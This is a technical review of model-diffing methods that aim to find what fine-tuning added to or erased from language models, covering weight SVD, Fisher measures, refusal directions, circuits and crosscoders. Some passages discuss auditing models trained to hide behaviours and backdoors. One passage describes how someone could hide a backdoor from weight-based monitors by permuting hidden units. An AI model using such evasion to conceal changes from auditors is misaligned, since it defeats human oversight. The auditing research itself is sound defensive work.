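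Singular vectors also did poorly at telling harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The test used low-rank adapters on different matrices from the ones Zhong and Raghunathan chose, so it isn't a direct test of their monitor.

### Keeping one direction, or describing the change in words

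*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) goes further, keeping only the largest direction. It replaces each $\Delta W$ with its first term, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, and examines the resulting model. It tests this on AuditBench, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 troubling behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, into 56 models that don't admit to them when asked. According to a forum post on the method, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, the truncation can isolate the implanted behaviour while discarding the training that taught the model to hide it.

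The method did much better than earlier ones on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned it from example conversations. All 14 behaviours are additions. Truncation could make losses harder to find, because it discards the smaller changes that may have caused them.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the largest directions into words. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should rank near the top. Their best version, which accounts for what later layers do to a direction, ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so in those cases the method had detected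 the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. They did not test whether the method can detect what post-training erases.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes a tuned model describe its own changes. They created 4,760 small weight differences, each making the model bring up a particular topic after a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. With Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. A second adapter, trained to give the headline behind a set of invented news stories, scored 4.22.

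Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. An adapter trained to report the secret codes found none of the 100 in any of the five models tested. Both successful tests involved information added to the model, and since an adapter doesn't transfer even from topics to headlines, there is little reason to expect it to report forgotten facts. Training an adapter to do that would probably take thousands of models, each with a known set of forgotten facts.

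### Weighing a change by how sensitive safety is to it

A better measure of damage would give more weight to changes that affect the ability in question. The Fisher information matrix does this for small changes. For a change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately

$$KL(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta, \qquad F = E\left[\nabla \log \pi_0(y|x)\, \nabla \log \pi_0(y|x)^\top\right]$$

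where the average runs over prompts that test the ability and the reference model's answers to them. In the two-by-two example, two parameters moved by 3 and 0.1. If $F$ has 0.001 for the first and 10 for the second, and zeros elsewhere, the divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.009 + 0.1)$, or about 0.05. The smaller change is responsible for 92% of it.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this idea to measure the overlap between a weight change and the directions that matter for safety:

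$$OS = (P\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))^\top F\,(P\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W))$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}$ turns the matrix into one long vector, and $P$ is a random projection that shrinks it to 4,096 numbers, because the full Fisher matrix of a language model is far too large to compute. They estimated $F$ from 100 safe replies. They then tuned two small assistants on seven datasets and had a judge model rate the harmfulness of their replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. These are the ratings after full fine-tuning:

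| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The overlap score was clearly higher for the last three datasets than for the three harmless ones at the top. But reading the data would also have shown that it was harmful, since bad medical advice is easy to recognize. The selected Alpaca examples are a better test because they look harmless. The researchers chose them because they push the weights in a similar direction to harmful examples. Training on them badly damaged the safety of both models, yet their overlap scores didn't clearly stand out from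 those of the harmless group. The mathematics problems made Qwen almost as harmful, despite a low score. With low-rank adapters, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness on any of the data.

Springer and colleagues also offer a theory of why harmless training damages safety. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss, the weights after a short training time $t$ are

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 - t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

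Even if $g$ avoids the sensitive directions, the second term can bend the path into them. The movement along them then grows with $t^2$ and the damage grows at least as fast as $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies this minimum damage by 16. The paper's claim that such damage is inevitable holds only if the bending is strong enough. The experiments didn't measure the bending because that would have taken too much computation.

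*When Safety Routing Breaks*, from September 2026, uses Fisher measurements to locate the weak point in the final layers. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest Fisher value in the last feed-forward output matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. In the middle layers, the values for refusals fell. The paper concludes that tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the step that turns this recognition into a refusal.

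The loss of refusals may have caused part of the 11-fold rise, rather than the other way around. The gradients used to compute these Fisher values shrink as a model becomes certain to refuse and grow again when it is less certain, though that wouldn't explain the fall in the middle layers. The contrast with general ability is also less sharp than the paper suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate rose from 6% to 75%, but the MMLU score fell from 69% to 55%.

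Some evidence suggests that the refusals were only suppressed. Ten safety examples brought the rate of successful attacks back to 0%, but the model may have learned to refuse anew, as with Zheng and colleagues' ten refusals. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 60% to 2% in one version and from 86% to 35% in another, but such a phrase supplies much of the refusal.

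Both Fisher methods need examples of the behaviour they are meant to protect. A developer can use them to test a suspicion about refusals, but won't have a Fisher matrix for an ability they didn't think to check, such as Portuguese.

### Separating the new skill from the damage

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) try to remove the damage without knowing which abilities were lost. They assume that the useful part of tuning lies in a few large singular values of the weight change, while thousands of noisy training steps add many small ones that bring no benefit and harm other abilities. The singular values of a purely random matrix stay below a known limit, so larger ones suggest real structure. For a square matrix, their method keeps every singular value above about 2.86 times the median and sets the rest to zero. The repaired model is the reference model plus what remains of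 the change.

They tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven tasks each and tested them on nine unrelated benchmarks. In 13 of the 14 tuned models, at least one benchmark fell by 3 points or more. Training Qwen on medical questions cut its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 93.0% to 1.1%. Of the 126 scores in all, 55 rose by at least 3 points and 30 fell by at least 3. The table compares the repair with simply averaging the weights of the two models:

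| | Spectral repair | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Damage repaired | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Gains on unrelated tests kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Performance on the new task kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Unaffected scores still within 3 points | 85.4% | 90.2% |

The spectral repair was better than averaging mainly at keeping the gains. It reversed about 88% of the GSM8K collapse, which would bring the score back to roughly 82%, but averaging reversed 92%. On Llama, averaging had the better balance in four of the seven tuned models and tied in two, although the spectral repair had the higher combined score across all seven. Because averaging does not distinguish signal from noise, the repaired scores are only weak evidence that noise caused the damage.

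The method also restored some safety, without using any safety data. Training on a language puzzle task had lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 88% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84%. On another test, which rates how harmful the replies are, the repair reversed only about half of the increase in harmfulness. The repair can also lower safety. Qwen's refusal rate had risen from 95% to 99.5% after medical training, and the repair reduced it to 91.5%, below its original level.

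Losses do not always lie in the small singular values of the weight difference, so a developer cannot find all the damage by checking those values alone. Palit and colleagues restored old facts in OLMo 2 1B with the opposite edit, removing the strongest direction from each weight change and keeping the rest. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that their method can fail when the useful part of tuning is spread over many small directions.

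### Forgetting in the words that training never uses

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models further on new kinds of text, such as Korean, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting English and code. Much of this forgetting came from the output embeddings, the matrix with one row of weights for each token the model can produce. Freezing only the entries of this matrix with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing the corresponding entries in the rest of the model had almost no effect.

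The explanation starts with how the model scores a token. It multiplies the final activations $h$ by that token's row $w_t$, and the gradient for the row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ and $y$ is the token that actually comes next. If an English word never appears in the Korean text, the indicator is always 0, and every step makes the word slightly less likely. These pushes are tiny but nearly all point the same way. Adam still turns them into full-sized steps, because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients.

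Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to that divisor, which scales a step by $s/(s+\epsilon)$ for gradients of typical size $s$. With $s = 5 \times 10^{-8}$ and the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the step keeps 83% of its size. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone, which would reduce the same step to 0.05% of its size. This prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of 0.4 to 12 billion parameters, generally without reducing the new learning. The results for one of the smaller models varied widely between runs. An eighth model, with 160 million parameters, collapsed at its normal learning rate.

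Editing the same rows after training recovered less than 5%. By then, other changes in the same matrix had adapted to the drift and helped preserve the old abilities. Removing the shared drift did not improve those abilities and made the model worse at the new text, while removing the other changes increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4. So a developer can know which weights caused the loss and still be unable to reverse it by editing them. This doesn't contradict Abro and Tahir's result, because their repair worked on a different kind of damage and edited matrices throughout the model.

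Counting tokens before training can roughly rank new datasets by how much forgetting they will cause. Han and colleagues calculated how often the next token in the old text is one that appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia 410M, this share was 34% with mathematics as the new data, 56% with code and 63% with Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order. The ranking held within each of three models, but the count didn't predict how much a different model would forget.

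The result matters less for ordinary assistant training in English. When the new data were Alpaca instructions, most of the forgetting occurred in the body of the model instead, and raising $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings prevented only 6% to 15% of it. Also, the study measured how well models predict text, which is weak evidence about particular facts or refusals.

### What the weights alone cannot tell

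The term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ changes a model's output only when the activations contain the pattern $v_i$, and the weights don't show which prompts produce that pattern or how often users send them. The effect also depends on what later layers do with $u_i$. In the two-by-two example, an increase of 0.1 turned a refusal into compliance because the reference model had refused by a margin of only 0.05. If the margin had been 5, the model would still have refused after the same change.

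Two models can behave identically and have very different weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward block, along with the weights that connect to them, doesn't change any output. The weight difference then becomes large in every direction and can hide the real change. Ordinary tuning doesn't do this, but someone trying to hide a backdoor could. They could also train only the matrices that read the model's internal state. Methods that examine the matrices that write to it, such as *Watch the Weights*, would then find nothing.

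A developer has to run prompts through both models to learn which inputs are affected and how badly. The weight difference can help choose those prompts. The developer can search logged conversations for the ones that align most strongly with its largest directions and try those first, then add a random sample to have some chance of finding losses outside those directions. Comparing the two models' activations on these prompts then shows how much of the weight change takes effect on each one.

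## Comparing activations along chosen directions and circuits

To compare activations, a developer runs the same prompts through both models and records the vector each computes at a chosen layer, usually at the last token before the reply. The simplest summary is the mean difference, which is the tuned model's vector minus the reference model's, averaged over many prompts. Its length measures how far training has shifted the activations overall. But as with weights, the largest change may not be the important one, so most studies choose a direction linked to one behaviour and measure how the activations change along it.

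### Direction, size and overall similarity

For refusals, researchers usually subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

$$r = \mu_{harmful} - \mu_{harmless}$$

The refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is this vector scaled to length 1. Increasing the activations' component along $\hat{r}$ makes a model refuse, and removing that component makes it comply. The cosine between the two models' refusal directions, $\hat{r}_{before} \cdot \hat{r}_{after}$, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The projection $\hat{r} \cdot h$ measures how far a single activation $h$ extends along the direction.

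The cosine ignores size. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 5, and the projections in each group of prompts follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection, harmful requests | 10 | 4 |
| Average projection, harmless requests | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 31% |

If nothing else separates the two groups, $r$ has shrunk from 10 to 4 without changing direction. The cosine is therefore still exactly 1, even though the model has stopped refusing most harmful requests. A separation score, defined as the gap between the groups divided by the sum of their standard deviations, does reflect the change, falling from 2.5 to 1.0.

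A smaller projection doesn't prove a loss either, because later layers may have adapted to it. If tuning had also lowered the threshold from 5 to 2, the model would still refuse 84% of harmful requests, but it would also refuse 16% of harmless ones.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no chosen direction. For each model, one subtracts the average activation and computes the inner product $K_{ij}$ between the activations for every pair of prompts $i$ and $j$. CKA is then the cosine between the two tables of inner products:

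$$CKA = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^{before}_{ij} K^{after}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K^{before}_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K^{after}_{ij})^2}}$$

CKA stays at 1 if training rotates all the activations together or scales them by the same factor. It also gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most between prompts. Suppose the prompts in the example also differ in topic, along another direction with a standard deviation of 10 that tuning doesn't change. CKA would then be about 0.98, even though refusals have collapsed.

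Both refusal directions should be computed from the same prompts, because the averages are noisy. Suppose the true mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts are 10 apart, and each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. Two estimates from the same unchanged model, each using a different set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.55. With 1,000 of each, it would be about 0.92.

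### Refusal directions drift during ordinary tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, followed the refusal directions of three assistants through ten passes of training on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions. The directions drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass. In the Llama models the drift generally grew with depth, while in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers. The average success rate of attacks, most of them using jailbreak techniques, rose steeply:

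| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with a projection penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% |

The last column is the better evidence that drift contributes to the loss. Du and colleagues added a penalty for changing the projections of the training examples onto the original refusal direction. The penalty reduced the drift and prevented much of the damage in two of the models, with almost no effect on the new reasoning skill. In Llama 3 it helped little until they made it much stronger at the start of training, which brought the attack rate down to 37.9%. Such a penalty also restrains training in general, so applying it along a random direction would be a useful control.

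Drift that only accompanies a loss is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily during one training run will appear related. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that while Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, its weights moved steadily along directions associated with danger and its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1.

*RefusalGuard* tracks the refusal directions in two ways. One keeps the original model's directions and measures the tuned model's projections onto them, and the other estimates new directions from the tuned model and compares the two sets. For several directions at once, with orthonormal bases $B_0$ and $B_t$ of $k$ directions each, its drift score is

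$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. With a single direction, this is 1 minus the absolute cosine. In Llama 3.1 8B, projections shrank and drift grew as attacks became more successful, but the team had trained that model on ten harmful examples. The curves therefore show what deliberate damage looks like, which may not match the effects of ordinary tuning.

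Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. They trained three of them on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and compared activations in the last layer, using CKA and a separation score like the one in the example:

| Guard model | Refusals, before and after | CKA with original | Separation, before and after |
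|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85%, 0% | 0.00 | 0.68, 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 5%, 15% | 0.83 | 0.62, 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35%, 5% | 0.83 | 0.97, 1.01 |

On a larger set of harmful requests, the attack success rate measured with WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. It rose on all four benchmarks, from 14% to 27% on AdvBench but only from 6.2% to 9.4% on HarmBench.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that CKA and separation predict safety better than the distance the activations have moved. Their results give this mixed support. WildGuard and LlamaGuard had the same CKA, but after tuning WildGuard refused less and LlamaGuard refused more. WildGuard's separation rose slightly even though it let more attacks through. The refusal rates come from only 20 prompts, so WildGuard's fall from 35% to 5% is a difference of six replies. A keyword search classified the replies, and it couldn't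 classify 90% of the original LlamaGuard's.

Granite Guardian's results look more like a technical fault than forgetting. Its CKA, its separation and the distance between the two groups were all exactly zero, which would happen if the model produced identical activations for every prompt. That would be surprising after so little training.

The evidence against using distance alone is stronger. After WildGuard was trained with a penalty that protects directions important to safety, its attack success rate was 3.6%, lower than before any tuning. Yet its activations had moved almost exactly as far within those directions as they had without the penalty (17.17 compared with 17.21).

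### A test on 20 released checkpoints

A useful warning sign should work on models tuned in ways the tester didn't choose. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested this on 20 public checkpoints from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Twelve had 1 to 2 billion parameters, four had 8 billion and four had 27 billion. They compared each checkpoint's refusal direction at one middle layer with that of the official assistant from the same family.

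The table shows the 12 small checkpoints. "Gap kept" is the separation between harmful and harmless prompts at that layer, as a share of the official assistant's separation. The safety score averages five benchmarks and runs from 0 to 100. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Checkpoint | Trained for | Cosine | Gap kept | Safety points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | Content safety | 0.18 | 10% | 14.2 |
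| Pretrained base (Llama) | No post-training | 0.40 | 45% | 17.5 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | Programming | 0.41 | 48% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Tool use | 0.71 | 41% | −18.5 |
| CyberXP Agent (Llama) | Assessing cyber threats | 0.86 | 75% | 2.0 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (Llama) | Tool use | 0.88 | 85% | 5.7 |
| DynaGuard (Qwen) | Screening requests | 0.92 | 104% | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | Programming | 0.97 | 95% | 13.5 |
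| APIGen-FC (Llama) | Tool use | 0.98 | 94% | 1.1 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | Following instructions | 0.98 | 111% | −6.2 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | Harmful requests | 0.98 | 79% | 2.7 |
| Abliterated (Llama) | Removing refusals | 1.00 | 100% | 1.9 |

The cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but it didn't reliably show whether a model had become less safe. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points even though its refusal direction barely changed and it kept 95% of the gap, so measuring size as well as direction wouldn't have revealed the loss. Qwen3-1.7B-FC's direction changed considerably, yet the model became much safer. Two checkpoints tuned on the same dataset of harmful requests had very different cosines, 0.98 (Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters) and 0.21 (Llama, 8 billion).

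Han and Takahashi measured the overall link with a rank correlation, which is −1 if every lower cosine goes with a larger loss and 0 if there is no trend. It was −0.23 for the 12 small checkpoints and at most 0.3 in size for all 20. But their measure of loss averaged safety with help with cyberattacks, refusals of harmless requests and general ability, and a refusal direction has no obvious connection with general ability. DynaGuard lost 10 points on that average without becoming less safe.

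The correlation for the 12 small checkpoints is about −0.5 when only the safety losses in the table are used, but it depends on the three checkpoints with the lowest cosines. Among the other nine, it is close to zero. At the tested layer, the weights of those three all differed from the official assistant's by 18.3%, while no other small checkpoint differed by more than 4%. One of the three is the pretrained base model, so the other two were probably tuned from it and never had the official assistant's safety training. The cosine may be good at detecting a model that never learned to refuse like the official assistant, but poor at measuring how much safety a tuned assistant has lost.

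A sample this small can't rule out a useful link. With 20 checkpoints, an observed correlation of −0.3 is compatible with a true value from about −0.66 to 0.16. Detecting a true correlation of −0.5 four times out of five would take about 29 checkpoints, and a correlation of −0.3 would take about 85. Each of the larger sizes also has only four checkpoints, all from one model family, so the study can't show whether the link strengthens with size. It does establish, through a clear counterexample, that a high cosine isn't enough to approve a release.

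The safety scores are also noisy, which would weaken any real correlation. When Han and Takahashi checked three judge models against each other, all three agreed on only 22% of the replies. Han and Takahashi also gave every checkpoint a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the loss in refusals. That could be why the model edited to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points.

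Measuring at a different layer, or averaging over several tokens instead of using the last one, changed the cosine by about 0.5 for several checkpoints. One 27-billion-parameter model had a cosine of 1.00 at layer 28 because its developer had trained only layers 48 to 63, so the activations at layer 28 could not have changed. A developer should therefore measure several layers, including some after the last one that training altered, and choose them before looking at the safety results.

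### Tracing which attention heads a task uses

A refusal direction covers one behaviour at one layer, whereas a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, often across many layers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, May 2026) compares circuits in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT and RL on science questions. The circuits consist of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

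To find a circuit, they take two versions of a question that need different answers, for example because one names another molecule. While the model reads the first version, they replace part of each head's output with its output on the second:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{first} + m_h\,a_h^{second}$$

They then adjust the values $m_h$, each between 0 and 1, to replace as few heads as possible while still making the model give the second version's answer. A head whose $m_h$ ends up near 1 carries information that determines the answer, and belongs to the circuit.

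Differential circuit vulnerability is the degree to which one kind of training weakens a circuit more than another does. The team calls a head vulnerable if

$$m_h^{SFT} < m_h^{RL} - \delta$$

for a chosen margin $\delta$, meaning that the head matters clearly less after SFT than after RL. They searched for circuits separately in each model:

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Original circuit's heads kept | Expected from random choice |
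|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 297 of 576 | 100% | – |
| After SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| After RL | 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column isn't in the paper. Choosing 265 of the 576 heads at random would include 46% of the original circuit on average, so the circuit after SFT overlaps with the original only slightly more than chance. Either SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search gives unstable results. Repeating the search on the original model with a different random seed would help show which.

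The difference between SFT and RL was small while the models had learned little of the new task, and grew as they improved. Models trained with SFT learned the task faster. Neither method selectively changed the heads that had mattered most to the original model, since a head's importance was almost uncorrelated with its change in $m_h$ (−0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL).

According to Rojas Nunez and colleagues, the RL model kept more of its old abilities than the SFT model did, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. They conclude that KL alone can't explain forgetting. In their view, RL can change which answers a model prefers while leaving the underlying computation in place, and SFT can disrupt that computation while the outputs still look similar. This would complicate the account in *RL's Razor*, where a smaller KL was associated with less forgetting.

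However, the experiment doesn't compare the two methods directly, because the team started RL from the SFT model and the RL model had therefore been through both. A larger KL after the extra training isn't surprising, and the result can't show that RL alone would have preserved the circuit. The paper also gives no figures for KL or for the old abilities, so readers can't judge how large the disagreement is. The circuit is for answering science questions, which is the new task, so changes in it are only indirect evidence about what the model forgot. To check for lost Portuguese, a developer would need to find the circuit for Portuguese in the reference model and test whether it still works after tuning.

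### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

The methods for refusals and circuits require a developer to choose a behaviour in advance. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) return to the plain mean difference in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (ICLR 2026). They show that after training on a narrow topic, this difference reveals the topic even on unrelated text.

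The Activation Difference Lens runs 10,000 random web texts through both models and averages the difference between their activations at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. It interprets the average difference in two ways. The first inserts it into a short prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records which tokens the model predicts. The second adds a multiple of it to the tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates whatever training added. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the first technique produced tokens such as "Culinary". Under the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a scientific baking manual.

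To test whether this helps an investigator, the team gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5. The agent had to work out what 33 tuned models had learned, and could also send five prompts to both models. The tuned models had been trained on false facts, bad advice, a hidden preference for cats and a word to keep secret from the user.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad topic identified | Most details identified |
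|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences therefore helped far more than dozens of extra questions did. They still worked when the team compared against the pretrained base model, although that comparison also included all of the ordinary assistant training. The narrow topic dominated the much broader changes in this average, so other changes would be hard to see there.

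The signal seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by making cake-related words more likely in every context. The team replaced the tuned model's activations along the difference with the reference model's and left the rest unchanged. The tuned models then became worse at predicting their training documents, but Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model became better at predicting ordinary web text. The constant bias had therefore reduced those two models' general ability somewhat. In Gemma 3 1B, removing the bias made ordinary text slightly harder to predict, though no more so than replacing activations along unrelated directions did.

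Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 training documents and added different amounts of web text. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic, and with twice as much web text, steering had almost no detectable effect. The models generally still learned the false facts, though Llama 3.2 1B learned them less well.

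Broad assistant training left little or no trace, so the lens is unlikely to help with most released assistants. It also shows only what training added. For a model tuned on contracts, it would probably produce legal terms but not show whether the model had lost its ability to use Portuguese. Mixing in pretraining text is also a common way to prevent forgetting, so a weak signal could come from a model that has lost very little or from one whose losses are unrelated to the training topic.

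## Comparing learned features with crosscoders

An average activation difference combines everything that tuning changed into a single vector, so one large change can hide the rest. A crosscoder instead breaks both models' activations into thousands of simpler parts, called features, and estimates how strongly each model uses each one. Researchers don't have to choose a behaviour in advance, so the method could help find losses that no one thought to test for. A feature found only in the base model is the natural candidate for such a loss. So far, researchers have used crosscoders almost entirely to find what tuning added.

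### How a crosscoder works

The crosscoder is based on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents one model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues extended the idea to two models that share a dictionary.

To train one, researchers run the same text through both models and record the activation vectors at one layer, $h^{base}$ and $h^{tuned}$, for each token. An encoder reads the two vectors together and computes one number for each feature $j$:

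$$f_j = \max\left(0,\; e_j^{base}\cdot h^{base} + e_j^{tuned}\cdot h^{tuned} + b_j\right)$$

Training keeps most of these numbers at zero, so that around 100 features out of tens of thousands are active on a typical token. Two decoders then rebuild the two models' activations from the same numbers:

$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + c^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{tuned} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{tuned} + c^{tuned}$$

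The vectors $d_j^{base}$ and $d_j^{tuned}$ are what feature $j$ adds to each model's activations, and $c$ is a constant. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 note from Anthropic, give the original loss as

$$L = E\left[\sum_m \|h^m - \hat{h}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{tuned}\|\right)\right]$$

where $m$ runs over the two models. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, charges for every active feature in proportion to the length of its two decoder vectors.

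If a feature is of no use in rebuilding one model's activations, the penalty shrinks its decoder vector for that model towards zero. The relative length of the two vectors therefore seems to show which model a feature belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure it as

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{tuned}\| - \|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{tuned}\|, \|d_j^{base}\|)}\right)$$

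In a separate paper from their one on the Activation Difference Lens, they call a feature base-only if $\Delta_j$ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it is at least 0.9.

Suppose a feature for Portuguese text has a decoder vector of length 1 in the base model and 0.05 in a model tuned on contracts. Then $\Delta_j$ is 0.025, and the feature counts as base-only. If the tuned model's vector had length 0.5, $\Delta_j$ would be 0.25, which is outside all three groups. Someone who inspects just the base-only features would miss an ability that tuning had halved.

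### Why many exclusive features turned out to be shared

Early users of crosscoders assumed that tuned-only features represented concepts the model had learned during tuning. Minder and colleagues found that most of these features were also in the base model, and they traced the mistake to two effects of the L1 penalty.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage". If a feature has strength $a$ in one model and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $x$, this part of the loss is $(a-x)^2 + \lambda x$, which is lowest at $x = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the crosscoder reconstructs a feature of strength 1 in the tuned model with strength 0.8, but if the same feature has strength 0.2 in the base model, it reconstructs it there with strength zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the tuned model, although the base model has a weaker version.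 The same should happen in reverse, so an ability that tuning had weakened to a fifth of its strength could appear to have vanished.

The second effect is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only copy and a tuned-only copy. If the shared feature has activation 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 in both models, the penalty is $\lambda(1+1)$. If the two copies each have activation 1, the penalty is the same, $\lambda(1+0) + \lambda(0+1)$. Training therefore doesn't favor the single feature, and an ability that hasn't changed can appear as both a loss and a gain. In the crosscoder they trained with the L1 penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and tuned-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction.

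About 60% of those pairs were active mainly in different contexts. In these cases, the two models seem to represent the same concept but use it at different times, which is a change but not the loss of a concept.

To detect both effects, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It takes a supposedly tuned-only feature and asks how much of its tuned decoder vector is present in the base model's activations:

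$$\beta_j^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{tuned} - h^{base}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, with the solution

$$\beta_j^{base} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{tuned}\cdot h^{base}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{tuned}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The same calculation on the tuned model's activations gives $\beta_j^{tuned}$, and the ratio of the two is $\nu_j = \beta_j^{base}/\beta_j^{tuned}$. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens, and the concept it represents is present at full strength on all 100 in the tuned model but on only 70 in the base model. The ratio is then 0.7, so the feature isn't tuned-only, even if its decoder norms make it look that way.

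Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and on the reconstruction error shows which effect occurred. The missing feature is in the error after complete shrinkage, whereas after latent decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because other features account for it. To check a feature that post-training appears to have erased, one would swap the models, using $d_j^{base}$ and dividing the tuned model's $\beta$ by the base model's.

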